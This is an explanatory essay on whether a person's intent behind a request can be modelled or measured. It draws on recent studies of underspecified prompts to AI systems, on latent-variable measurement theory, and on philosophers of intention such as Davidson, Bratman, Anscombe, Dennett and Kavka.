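# Can a Person's Internal Intent Be Modelled or Measured?

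## Intention, intent and the request a person makes

A person's intent is the set of conditions an outcome must meet to be what that person wants. Nobody else can see it, so an assistant, whether a colleague or a piece of software, has to work from what the person says or does. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have each used their own methods to ask whether anyone can represent or measure the intent behind those words and actions. Peng (2026), in *Intent Signal Theory*, imagines a user who types "Write a competitive analysis for our product" into an AI system and gets back a polished document about the consumer market. But the user sells to large companies, and she wanted the comparison to use her firm's own benchmarks, in a tone fit for the board. She included none of this in her request, so someone who checked the document against the request alone would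 find nothing wrong with it.

The user's *intention* is a state of mind in which she has settled on getting this competitive analysis written. Her *intent* is the content of that state, the conditions the document must meet. The request is only the sentence she typed. Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, but many separate a mental attitude from its content. If one person believes it will rain and another hopes it will, their attitudes differ but the content is the same. Similarly, a colleague who would like to see a competitive analysis but hasn't decided to get one may want exactly the same document as the user. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, builds on this separation and therefore lets an intent come from a desire as well as from an intention.

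Evidence about whether a person is committed to a project is often no evidence about her conditions for it, and vice versa. If a user has booked the boardroom and asked for the analysis twice, she has probably made up her mind, but neither fact helps anyone work out which customers she sells to. A complete list of her conditions would not be enough to work out whether she will go through with the project.

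Her request is a *proxy*, an observable stand-in for the intent, as is a rating, a choice between two drafts or a signal from a brain scanner. Calling these proxies assumes that there is an intent for them to stand in for. Peng makes this assumption openly, treating the user as having a fixed goal before she types and counting every loss against that goal. (Peng keeps the word "proxy" for a written, itemised description of the goal and calls the prompt a "carrier".) The assumption is reasonable for a user who knows who her readers are, but much less so for one who is still thinking.

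### What requests leave out

In Peng's companion experiments, a written specification stands in for the intent. The experimenter deletes one element at a time from the prompt and scores how much of the specification the output still reproduces, on a weighted scale from 0 to 1. An AI judge also scores how well the output meets the goal overall. 25.7% of the Chinese outputs and 58.6% of the English ones received a 5 from the judge but scored below 0.8 on the specification. Human raters scored a sample of 60 outputs and gave those in this group an average of 3.12. The overall score therefore missed a good deal of what was lost from the specification. Peng invented the prompting scheme under test and co-founded a company that develops prompt-writing tools, and the results have not yet been independently replicated.

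Other groups have found something similar, though. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks with parts of the instructions missing or ambiguous. When the constraints were the unclear part, the agents finished only 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with full instructions, but their compliance fell by 73 points. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred details in questions for research agents, which are programs that search the literature and write long reports with citations. The reports then covered less of what the full question had asked for, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader could not have detected the problem by checking only the references.

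In these studies the missing detail certainly existed, because the researchers had removed it themselves. Real requests are harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues also collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and picked out 203 cases in which the researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the last version contained information missing from the first. The researcher had added a limit of scope such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), a precise technical term (37%), or a preference about the answer itself (33%), and sometimes more than one of these. The sample is small and, more importantly, such a log cannot show whether the researcher had the added information in mind from the start or settled on it while reading the first answer.

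A request can leave out facts as well as intent. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous request, which leaves open what problem the person means to pose, from one that poses its problem clearly but omits the facts needed to solve it. A patient who asks for the right dose of a drug may have a clear aim but not have mentioned a kidney condition. The price list of the user's firm is another such fact. An assistant that obtains it learns something about the firm but nothing new about what the user wants.

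### Underconstrained, underexpressed and indeterminate intent

Ram and colleagues distinguish three conditions the intent might be in when the assistant has all the facts but some details of the document are still open.

An *underconstrained* intent leaves the detail open, and any reasonable choice would do. Someone who asks a housemate to pick up a pint of milk does not usually care which shop it comes from.

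An intent is *underexpressed* when the person has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it. Ram and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants a monitoring system to report when a toddler is "getting into mischief". The parent may know exactly what counts as mischief but be unable to write down the criteria.

An intent is *indeterminate* when the person has no answer yet on the point in question but is not indifferent, because they would accept some options and reject others if offered them. Someone who wants a bedroom painted "a warm colour" may have no shade in mind, turn down the first orange on the chart, and be delighted with an ochre they had never considered.

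Only the parent has an answer that someone else could recover. In the milk example there is nothing to find, because every shop meets the condition, so asking about shops would waste time. In the bedroom example, there is no fact about which shade the person wants until the chart comes out. An hour earlier, even a perfect mind-reader would find only "warm".

A critic could reply that the person was already disposed to like the ochre, and that a disposition is a fact that a good enough method could discover. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models users roughly this way. Its example is someone who asks an AI system for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the draft, and cannot say what tone would be better. One version is too emotional and the next too distant, and the person realises only after several more turns that the essay should be restrained but still revealing.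 In the model, this last requirement is part of a tree of requirements from the start, but the simulated user cannot voice it until the assistant brings it up. Kim and colleagues grant that real users may instead construct what they want entirely through the exchange, which their model leaves out.

The strength of the critic's reply depends on how stable the disposition is. If the person would have chosen the ochre regardless of the other colours on the chart and their order, there was something to discover. If they would have been equally happy with a terracotta from another chart, they had only a readiness to choose beforehand, which is less than a choice. Ram and colleagues say that when a system generates candidates for the user to pick from, a different set would have produced a different intent.

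A single request can have all of these gaps. The user with the product may not care about the font, may know exactly who her customers are, and may not yet know how blunt she wants the section on her own firm's weaknesses to be. An observer can't easily tell these gaps apart. Someone who hesitates over "What tone would you like?" may lack the words or may not have decided. Ram and colleagues coded what each system's design presupposes about its users, because a published description of a system gives no access to the users' minds.

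### Intent as a latent variable

Psychologists have long worked with quantities that they cannot observe. A *latent variable* is a quantity that researchers infer from the observations it is supposed to explain; intelligence and self-esteem are the familiar cases. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, reviews several formal definitions, of which one of the most common turns on independence. Suppose that, across many users, three acts tend to go together: asking for a chart of contract sizes, deleting a paragraph about shoppers, and adding a page on corporate purchasing. If a hidden variable η, here the intended market, accounts for the pattern, then among users with the same η the acts no longer go together:

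P(Y₁, …, Y_K | η) = P(Y₁ | η) × … × P(Y_K | η)

Here each Y stands for one observed act. If η does not account for all the association among the acts, the model needs further hidden variables.

A model of this kind can fit the data well without settling whether anything in the person corresponds to η. Bollen is content to leave that question open and suspects that it may have no answer. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that it is hard to justify using such models unless one takes the variable to be real. They also point out that indefinitely many theories can explain any given set of data, so good fit does not establish that the variable is real. A successful model of users' choices is therefore not by itself evidence that each user had a definite intent before choosing.

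A *latent space* is a set of positions, usually with dimensions and distances, in which each position stands for one possible hidden state. For example, one could place every version of the analysis that the user might want on a plane, with formality along one axis and technical detail along the other, so that similar wants lie close together. Peng states that the dimensions used to divide an intent are a modelling choice and that no division is uniquely natural.

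An engineer can change an internal value in a language model or image generator and watch the output change. People have no such access to their own intent. Hieronymi (2006) concludes in *Controlling attitudes* that one can no more intend at will than believe at will. The standard example is Kavka's (1983) *The Toxin Puzzle*, in which a billionaire offers a reward for merely intending to drink a toxin, and a person who knows they don't have to drink it cannot form the intention. People do revise their intentions for reasons, and *Attitudinal Control* treats this as a form of control in its own right. For example, a user may well want something different after learning that the board has cancelled its meeting, but she can't change what she wants by ordering herself to.

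### Prediction, measurement and intervention

Claims to have modelled or measured someone's intent vary widely in strength. A method meets the standard of *prediction* if its forecasts of what the person will accept or do are more accurate than a sensible guess. For example, a system predicts well if it forecasts that the user will keep the draft about corporate customers, and such forecasts are right far more often than the guess.

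A model may predict which draft a person will choose while holding very little information about her. Suppose 70% of the people who send this request from a company account choose the corporate draft. Borsboom and colleagues describe two readings of such a figure for test questions. Either each person in the group has a 0.7 probability of giving the answer, or 70% of them would always give it and the other 30% never would. Applied to the drafts, the first reading allows for people being undecided, while the second means that each person's choice is fixed. If each person chooses only once, the data can't show which reading is correct, however many people are included.

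*Measurement* requires known reliability and validity. Reliability means that the same state gives about the same reading each time. In classical test theory, as Bollen sets it out, an observed score is Y = T + E, where T is the person's true score and E is an error that averages zero and does not vary with T. Reliability is then the share of the variation in Y that comes from T, or Var(T)/Var(Y). T is defined as the average over endless repetitions in which no answer influences a later one, a thought experiment that, as Borsboom and colleagues note, involves brainwashing the person between trials. This idealisation is especially awkward for intent, because people sometimes come to want something by being asked what they want. The definition is also too broad, because someone with no view about tone who ticks "formal" every time because it is at the top of the list still has a true score,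 and a very consistent one.

Validity rules this person out. *The concept of validity* (2004), by the same three authors, argues that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. The paper presents this as a break with prevailing theory, which focuses more on meaning and correlation. The stricter definition suits intent because the existence of the attribute is often in doubt.

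To meet the standard of *intervention*, researchers must show that the measured state causes the behaviour. Validity does not cover this. A thermometer is valid if temperature drives the reading, but showing that the temperature also melts the ice in the glass takes another experiment. For the user, researchers would change her intended market from companies to shoppers, keep everything else about her the same, and check whether she now picks the other draft. Since nobody can set an intent directly, they have to act indirectly, through an instruction, a payment or an electric current to the brain, for example, and each of these may alter the behaviour in ways that don't involve the intent.

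Comparisons between people are a poor substitute for evidence about one person. Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that a latent variable may cause differences between people's scores without having a causal role within any one person. Weinberger objected in 2015 that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within the person. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credited Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are. Whoever is right about intelligence tests, a claim about intent usually concerns one person on one occasion, such as the claim that a user chose a particular draft because of what she wanted. A model that fits ten thousand other users may predict her choice without being evidence that she made it for that reason.

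## What philosophers take an intention to be

A person can have a good reason for choosing a draft but choose it for a different reason. Much of the modern debate about intention starts from this distinction. Some philosophers hold that an intention is a state inside the person that causes action. Others locate it in the action itself, as the agent would explain it, or in the best overall interpretation of what the agent does. Sceptics think that people have less of a hidden inner life than they suppose, or less access to it. What measuring an intention would require depends on which of these views is right.

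### A state that causes action

Suppose the user who ordered a competitive analysis had two reasons: the board needs it, and it will embarrass a colleague who keeps praising a rival firm. Either reason would make sense of her order, but she may have acted on only one. Davidson discusses the difference between having a reason and acting on it in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He takes a reason to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (anything from a lifelong principle to a passing urge) and a belief that this action is of that kind. He calls the pair the *primary reason* and claims that it causes the action.

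Davidson's argument depends on the difference between having a reason for an action and acting because of it. A man may exercise, want to lose weight and think that exercise will help, and still be exercising only to impress his neighbour. His wish to lose weight would justify the exercise but does not explain it. Davidson's opponents said that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern of purposes and rules. But the man's wish and his exercise fit that pattern whether or not he exercises because of the wish. Davidson thought that only causation promised to account for the difference.

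The main objection was that causes come with laws, and no law connects reasons with actions. Threatened people do not always give in, for example. Davidson agreed that nobody will turn generalisations about how people respond to threats into precise laws, but denied that this prevents reasons from being causes. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Davidson thought some law must cover a reason and the action it causes, but that it may describe them in different terms, perhaps neurological ones. Similarly, if a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, nobody looks for a law about events reported on those pages.

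If Davidson is right, there is a real cause to look for, and the agent can be mistaken about it. Someone who poisons Charles may sincerely believe that he did it to spare Charles pain when he mainly wanted Charles out of the way. But Davidson also came to deny that any strict laws connect mental states with physical ones, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains. A scan could then pick out the event that caused the order, and rough correlations would still be possible, even if no exact rule translated the scan into "she wanted to inform the board".

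Davidson also raised a difficulty himself. A mountaineer is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson had hoped to say how a desire and belief must cause a movement for it to be intentional, but concluded that he could not do so without using the notion of intention itself. A researcher who detected the right desire and belief, followed by the right movement, would therefore still have to check whether the desire and belief had caused the movement in the right way.

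In his 1963 paper, Davidson did not treat the intention as one of the causes of an action. He argued that "the intention with which James went to church" refers to no state or event, and that talk of James's intention just redescribes his churchgoing in terms of its reasons. On this view, one could hope to detect only the desire and the belief. Davidson later withdrew part of this and took intending to act as the basic notion, because people intend to do many things that they never start.

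Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, begins with intentions about the future. People settle matters in advance, sometimes choosing between options that they find equally attractive. A user who likes two formats equally may pick one without coming to like it more, but she now briefs the designer on that format only. Bratman concludes that an intention is a distinct state, not a combination of desires and beliefs. Intentions are also subject to stricter standards than desires. Someone who knows that there is time today for only one of two activities, playing basketball or finishing a paper, can rationally want to do both but cannot rationally intend to do both.

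The plans that contain these intentions are usually partial. In Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), a prior plan settles one question, raises further questions about means, and rules out answers that do not fit. It should also be fairly stable, so that the person does not reopen the matter without a good reason. Measuring an intention would then mean checking, over hours or days, whether the user has stopped comparing formats, is working out how to get the data for the one she chose, and turns down suggestions that would clash with it. An accurate measurement could also leave some preferences blank. If she has settled on corporate customers but not yet thought about tone, a method that assigns her a preferred tone is wrong, even if its estimate has high confidence.

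Bratman also shows why one cannot simply infer an intention from a successful action. A player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The machines are linked so that it is impossible to hit both targets, and the player knows this. Trying for both is sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one. Suppose the player hits the first target by skill, and therefore intentionally. If the player *intended* to hit it, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit the other, and intending both would be irrational. Since the player isn't irrational, Bratman concludes that one can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that.

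Bratman argues that plans are useful because people have little time for deliberation and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. By settling things in advance, they can achieve goals they otherwise couldn't. This is his answer to a possible objection that plans are idle. One might object that if a person's desires and beliefs still favour a plan, they are enough to explain why she follows it, and if they no longer do, she is just being stubborn. Bratman gives a good explanation of why people would have plans, but only evidence about a particular user can show whether she has formed one about a particular document.

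### The answer to the question "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention*, first published in 1957, starts from actions rather than from a state that precedes them. One action has many descriptions, and the agent may know about it under some of them but not others. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father.

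For Anscombe, an action is intentional under a description if the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons, applies to it. The agent can reject the question by saying that she didn't know she was doing that, or that she noticed it only by watching herself. In an example from Frey (2023), Smith asks Jones why he is waking up poor Fido. Smith assumes that Jones means to wake Fido, and Jones can reject that description. The question also doesn't apply to the jerk that people sometimes give as they fall asleep. They know without looking that their body moved, but they don't know in the same way what caused it.

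This knowledge "without observation" is central to the account. A user who says "I'm ordering a comparison for the board" hasn't inferred this from watching her fingers. Anscombe's best-known example suggests that she may not be reporting something she found by looking inward either. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong. If the shopping list doesn't match the basket, the mistake may lie in what the man bought, and he can't correct it by changing the list. A statement of intention is more like the list. McDowell, whom Ozaltun quotes, accordingly speaks of Anscombe's opposition to "interiorizing what is known in intention".

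On this view, a researcher can learn a user's intention by asking her what she is doing and why, and an instrument that looked inside her would not be a better method. Her answers ("I'm typing a request", "to get a comparison", "so that the board can decide") give the order of means and ends in what she is doing, which is what the researcher wants to know. She may still lie, or she may be mistaken, because she cannot know that she is getting a comparison if none is under way.

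Davidson objected with the example of a man who presses hard on a pad, hoping to make ten carbon copies, but doubts that the tenth is coming through. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is. A defender of Anscombe can reply that he knows what he is doing under a more modest description, and that he would press harder if he saw a blank sheet. This saves the claim that he knows what he is doing, but the description he is sure of no longer mentions the ten copies he was trying to make. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, argues more generally that those who accuse Anscombe of confusion overlook the role of practical knowledge, the knowledge an agent has of an action as the one carrying it out. Anscombe's account is also least informative about a person who has decided on something but not yet begun, which is the case Bratman's account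 handles best.

### The best interpretation of behaviour

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) starts from how we ordinarily predict people. We assume that a person is roughly rational, work out what she would believe and want, and predict that she will act accordingly. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that the resulting criterion is broad. Anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict in this way counts as an *intentional system*, including some computers, regardless of whether it *really* has intentions.

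Dennett holds that the pattern an interpreter picks out is really there, and that intentions are therefore not just a convenient fiction. He illustrates this with several printings of the same row of black bars, each spoiled by a different amount of random speckle. One could describe such a picture by listing every dot, but "black bars, with some noise" is much shorter. The pattern is real because the shorter description works, even though it gets some dots wrong. Similarly, "she is preparing a report for the board" summarises thousands of keystrokes and lets an observer predict many more, though not when she will take a coffee break.

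Davidson, too, held that attributing beliefs and intentions to people depends on finding them largely rational, and he accepted that more than one set of attributions might fit all the evidence. He thought this harmless, comparing it to measuring the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thinks the sets can differ by more than a choice of scale. Suppose one interpretation is that the user wants a formal tone, and another is that she wants brevity. Each correctly predicts most of her choices, but they get a few different ones wrong. On Dennett's view, there may be no further fact that makes one of them her real intent.

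Measuring an intention would then mean comparing interpretations. A researcher would report how well the best one fits and how much worse the next one fits, and a near tie would be a finding about the user as well as the data. Someone who thinks intentions are inner causes would respond to a near tie by looking for better evidence, although theorems show that this has limits too.

In *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, Engel (1995) objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for this work, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the patterns relate to what goes on physically. Dennett had partly answered this in an earlier essay, where he imagined Martians who can predict every physical movement of a stockbroker placing an order. Unless they also see it as an order, they will miss that countless other movements, such as a phone call in different words, would have had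 the same effect on the market. The Martians do seem to be missing something real, but the example doesn't explain what about the broker keeps the pattern going. That is the part of Engel's objection that matters most to someone hoping to measure intent.

### Doubts about hidden depths

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, goes further in his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*. He argues that there is no store of beliefs, motives and intentions beneath the surface of thought, and that the brain improvises one thought at a time and produces an explanation when someone asks for it. He begins with Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train at the end of Tolstoy's novel. Asking what Anna truly wanted, beyond what Tolstoy wrote, makes little sense because she is fictional. Chater claims that a real Anna who had survived would be in much the same position, and that her interpretation of herself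 might differ from one day to the next. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which people fluently justify choices they did not make.

If this is right, asking about an intention often creates what it appears to measure. The obvious objection is that people are far too consistent for that, since they train for a marathon for six months or keep the same taste in prose for decades. Chater replies that each new thought draws on memories of earlier ones, so a person improvises within her own habits, as a jazz musician does. The reply is plausible, but it weakens his claim considerably. If the user's past thoughts would lead her to ask for a formal tone whenever the question came up, she has a stable disposition that somebody could discover, and Bratman would need little more to call her settled. Chater's argument is strongest when there is no such precedent, as with a question she has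 never considered.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers believes that intentions exist and cause behaviour, though he is often grouped with Chater. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he denies only that people have direct access to their intentions. He argues that people understand their own minds with the same faculty they use to understand others, and that it works from sensory material: what they see themselves do, what they feel, and their mental images and inner speech. When the user hears herself think "I'll send it tonight", the sentence is evidence of a decision rather than the decision itself, and she interprets it so quickly that she doesn't notice doing so.

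A scanner or a careful study of behaviour might then give a better reading of her intention than she could. Davidson and Anscombe would object that people normally state their intentions without any evidence. Some people also report thoughts that come with neither words nor images, which would leave a faculty of this kind little to interpret. Carruthers answers that fast, unconscious interpretation would feel exactly like direct knowledge, and that people notice no difference between misreading their own reasons and getting them right. Feeling certain is therefore poor evidence of direct access, but a person might still know some intentions directly and guess at others without being able to tell which is which.

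### The toxin puzzle

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, which Kavka stipulates is reliable, checks for the intention at midnight. If she has it, the money is in her bank account by ten that morning, and she is then free to change her mind.

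She first considers forming the intention, collecting the money and not drinking the toxin. But someone who at midnight expects not to drink does not intend to drink. She then considers going through with it, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. By the afternoon, however, the money is either in the account or not, and drinking would only make her ill. She does better not to drink in either case, and she can foresee this tonight. Kavka points out that if she plans to intend to drink and then change her mind after midnight, she at most intends to form an intention to drink.

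The remaining ways out involve changing the situation. She could agree to give her fortune to a political party she detests if she fails to drink, or hire a gunman to make sure she drinks. Either would give her a reason to drink, and the intention would follow easily. The contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. She tries to persuade herself that the money depends on drinking by looking for evidence that earlier winners all drank, but finds none. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and repeats "I will drink that toxin", but this doesn't produce the intention.

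Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than commands that people give themselves. The billionaire has given a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele, 1992) describes the usual account, on which the reasons that give rise to intentions are reasons for action, unlike the reason the billionaire offers.

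Some philosophers think the million can be won. David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it can be rational to carry it out, because a person who drinks and is rich is better off than one who never formed the intention. Others have suggested that intending to drink amounts to making oneself a promise. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that neither argument shows that drinking is rational because intending to drink is. The calculation with M supports Levy, since nothing that happened the previous night makes the toxin less unpleasant in the afternoon. Only someone who valued keeping her resolutions for its own sake would drink it, and that value would give her an ordinary reason to do so.

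The difficulty in the story is that a person cannot change her intention for a reward, even if someone else knows exactly what it is. The scanner works perfectly, so detection is not the problem.

### Settling a question and managing oneself

Hieronymi's explanation is that to intend something is to have settled the question of whether to do it. A person who settles that question thereby has the intention, with no further step. Hieronymi calls this *evaluative control*, and only reasons that bear on the question can play a part in it. The usefulness of having the intention usually bears on a different question, whether to bring the intention about. A person who finds that reason convincing ends up with a plan to change her own mind, which she then has to carry out like any other project. This is *managerial control*, the kind people have over cars and coffee cups.

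Belief works in the same way. Suppose someone can't sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home through a storm. Believing that they are safe would help her sleep, but that gives her no grounds for believing it. Her wish for sleep does give her a good reason to phone them, though it doesn't affect what she will find out. Hieronymi's example for intention is a country that would benefit from intending to retaliate, because the intention deters attack, but whose leaders would see no point in retaliating once an attack had happened. They might give themselves a reason to launch their bombs by rigging them to explode at home unless launched.

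The line between the two sorts of reason isn't always sharp. Hieronymi imagines a boss who doesn't care about a job but wants her employee to intend to finish it today. The employee can decide to do the job just to have the intention. This resembles the billionaire's offer but isn't puzzling, probably because little counts against doing the job, so a weak reason is enough, whereas the toxin would make the drinker ill. Kavka allows for this when he says that a person cannot intend to act without a reason "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act".

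A person can raise her hand for any reason she thinks worth acting on, such as winning a bet or making a joke, but she can't adjust her intent directly in this way. If she changes her mind about what to do, she has the new intention at once, but only considerations that bear on doing the thing in question can change her mind. She can also arrange, for any reason at all, to come to intend something, but making the arrangements is not yet intending it. Hieronymi (2010) holds in *Research Overview* that the inability to intend at will is not a shortcoming, since intending at will makes no more sense than a square circle. *Consequentialism and Coordination* argues that people have just as much control over forming attitudes, including intentions, as over acting. The two views are compatible if "control" includes answering questions, which Hieronymi also counts as a robust form of agency.

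The same goes for the details of what someone wants. Suppose an assistant writes better informal prose than formal prose. The quality of the writing is a reason to choose one document over another, so the user may decide to order the informal version, which changes the content of her intention. She may still wish for a formal one. Losing that wish would be convenient, but that does not make informal prose more attractive to her. She can read a few informal board papers that were well received, ask a board member what they prefer, or spend a day with the draft. Any of these might change what she wants, but she cannot choose the result beforehand.

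## Ways of representing intent as a formal object

The designer of a program that acts for someone has to choose a form in which to store that person's intent, such as a label from a list, a set of weighted conditions, a vector or a plan with steps. Each form can represent only some of the differences between intents, and some intents fit a given form badly or not at all.

### What would make intents a space

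The simplest way to represent intent is as a category from a fixed list. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, assigns the rounds of a conversation to such categories and counts how often users move from one to another. If a user's five rounds are search, search, writing, writing and search, two of the four transitions continue the same intent. This is enough for studying the course of a conversation. But two intents on a list can only be the same or different, and a request to analyse corporate customers would probably get the same label as one to analyse shoppers.

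A space of intents needs dimensions and usually a distance. Mathematicians normally require a distance to be zero only between identical points, equal in both directions, and never longer than a detour through a third point. The distance between two intents may not be equal in both directions. If a designer measures it by the work needed to correct the result, it will be unequal, because cutting ten pages to one takes less work than expanding one page to ten. Counting the conditions on which two intents differ avoids this problem, but it gives a wrong font the same weight as the wrong customers.

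A point in a space also has a value on every dimension, so it cannot represent a partial plan, such as that of the user who has chosen corporate customers but hasn't thought about tone. One could instead use a region containing every document about corporate customers, in any tone, but this would represent her indeterminate intent as an underconstrained one. A user who doesn't care about tone would get the same region, although the undecided user would reject some of those documents when she saw them.

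The space cannot represent some intents. Ram and colleagues describe EmoShortcuts, a system for animating avatars in which the user's only input is a slider for the strength of an emotion that the system has already recognised. A user who wants a different emotion cannot select it. VIVID generates four dialogues from a lecture, and the instructor picks the one that best fits the teaching purpose. The instructor cannot add a fifth, so a system that records the choice as the intent may be recording only the least bad option.

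### Real cause, construction or summary

A designer can also name a dimension, such as "formality", even if nothing in the person corresponds to it. In a 2003 article, Borsboom and colleagues consider three accounts of what a latent variable is. Operationalists see it as a summary of the data, such as a weighted sum of scores. Constructivists see it as a useful fiction. Realists hold that it exists independently of measurement, and usually also that it causes the scores.

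A problem for operationalism is that every new test creates a new variable. If "wanted formality" is just the score on a questionnaire, then a score computed from the user's edits measures something else, and nobody can ask which of the two measures her wishes better. Borsboom and colleagues' main argument for realism is based on error. If a researcher estimates that the user wants a formal tone and adds that the estimate may be wrong, there must be something for it to be wrong about. A constructivist could stop talking about error and ask only whether the model fits the observations, but Borsboom and colleagues show that this has an odd consequence. A model with one latent variable can fit the data as well as a model with two correlated ones. If "true" means only "fits the data", a researcher could estimate the correlation between two variables while assuming that there is only one.

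This argument shows what researchers assume when they use such a model, but the assumption may be false. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the tosses as answers to test questions. The results perfectly fitted the Rasch model, a standard testing model, although the tosses involved no ability.

Models also differ in the direction of explanation. In a *reflective* model, the latent variable explains the observations, as when a dominant personality leads someone to agree with "I would make a good military leader". In a *formative* model, the observations make up the variable. Socioeconomic status is the usual example, because a rise in salary raises a person's status and not the other way around. A reflective model is appropriate if the user's wish for formality leads her to delete jokes and add headings. A score that measures how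 complete her request is by adding up the details she included is formative, and nothing in her mind has to correspond to it.

The usual data also can't settle whether intents lie along dimensions or fall into types. A model with n continuous dimensions predicts the same averages, variances and correlations as a model with n + 1 types, so these statistics can't distinguish five dimensions of personality from six types of person. Likewise, a scale of how formal users want prose to be could fit their choices exactly as well as a division into two groups, one wanting formal prose and the other informal, so a designer who places users on the scale is assuming that they differ by degree.

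### Weighted dimensions

Peng's Intent Signal Theory divides a written description of the intent into dimensions e₁, e₂ and so on, and gives each a weight wᵢ. The weights add up to 1. A mask mᵢ is 1 if the prompt states the dimension and 0 if it does not. The *encoding loss* is the share of the weight that the prompt leaves out:

L = 1 − Σ wᵢmᵢ

Suppose the user's intent has four weighted dimensions: a comparison with rival products (0.3), a focus on corporate customers (0.3), her firm's own benchmarks (0.2) and a tone suited to the board (0.2). Her prompt, "Write a competitive analysis for our product", states only the first, so the loss is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

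Peng then scores the returned document in two ways. For each dimension, *structural recovery* rᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, whether the document has anything in the relevant place, and *fidelity recovery* fᵢ measures whether it has what the user wanted there. The totals are Σ wᵢrᵢ and Σ wᵢfᵢ. Suppose the document compares the rivals properly, discusses shoppers, uses standard industry benchmarks and has a tone that is half right. Its structural score is 1 because it has something in every place. Its fidelity score is 0.3 + 0 + 0 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4, because the user didn't want the shoppers or the standard benchmarks. Peng calls the missing 0.6 *intent drift*. It is smaller than the encoding loss because the model guessed part of the tone. A separate theorem concerns details that no model could guess.

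The formulas help locate a failure, since a high structural score with a low fidelity score points to plausible filler. But the numbers depend heavily on how the designer divides the intent. With equal weights on the four dimensions, the user's request has a loss of 0.75. If the designer splits "corporate customers" into industry and company size and keeps the weights equal, the loss rises to 0.8, although neither the request nor the user's wishes have changed. Peng accepts that the scale is a convention and that intent has no natural unit. Adding up the dimensions also lets a perfect tone make up for the wrong customers, even though that mistake may make the whole document useless to her.

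The main evidence comes from *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026), the companion study in which an AI judge gave full marks to many outputs with low fidelity scores. The two human raters scored these outputs well below the judge's 5, but they also gave an average of only 3.90 to ten outputs written from the complete prompts, where the judge gave 4.90. About a point of the gap is therefore probably due to the judge's generous scoring. Human and AI scores agreed much better on fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.695) than on overall quality (0.251), but this is weaker support than it seems because the two raters hardly agreed with each other about overall quality. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.006, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Both raters were research collaborators, and one already knew the prompting scheme.

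A more serious problem is that the fidelity score barely responded to the deletions. Peng sorts the 2,520 combinations of task, model and deleted dimension by whether fidelity stayed at 0.7 or above. Deleting the dimension raised the score by an average of 0.118 in the 795 that did and lowered it by 0.061 in the other 1,725, which works out to an average fall of about 0.005 overall. Sorting results by their outcome tends to put gains in one group and losses in the other even if the deletions have no effect, and Peng concedes that the threshold is partly circular. The overall fall may be so small because models guessed many of the deleted details correctly, or because the scale isn't sensitive enough to register their absence.

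The exact weights also made little difference. When Peng wrote prompts with carefully chosen weights, equal weights, or weights distorted at random by up to 30%, average fidelity stayed between 0.959 and 0.994. It dropped to between 0.750 and 0.861 only when the most and least important dimensions were swapped. A designer therefore can't use the outputs to determine whether audience deserves 0.3 or 0.25 of the weight.

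Both papers are preprints by Peng alone. The experiments had no users, so they could not have tested the assumption that a user's intent is fixed before she types. Peng measured fidelity against a complete prompt for each of 30 invented tasks, so a high score means that a document matches that prompt.

### Intent as a distribution of responses

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) represents a user's intent as the probability distribution they want a language model's responses to follow, rather than as dimensions of their wishes. Two prompts can then express the same intent even if they are about different things. One example in the paper asks whether a fair coin will land heads (1) or tails (0), and another asks whether a number drawn from between −1 and 1 is positive (1) or negative (0). Both call for a 1 half the time and a 0 half the time, so they count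 as the same intent.

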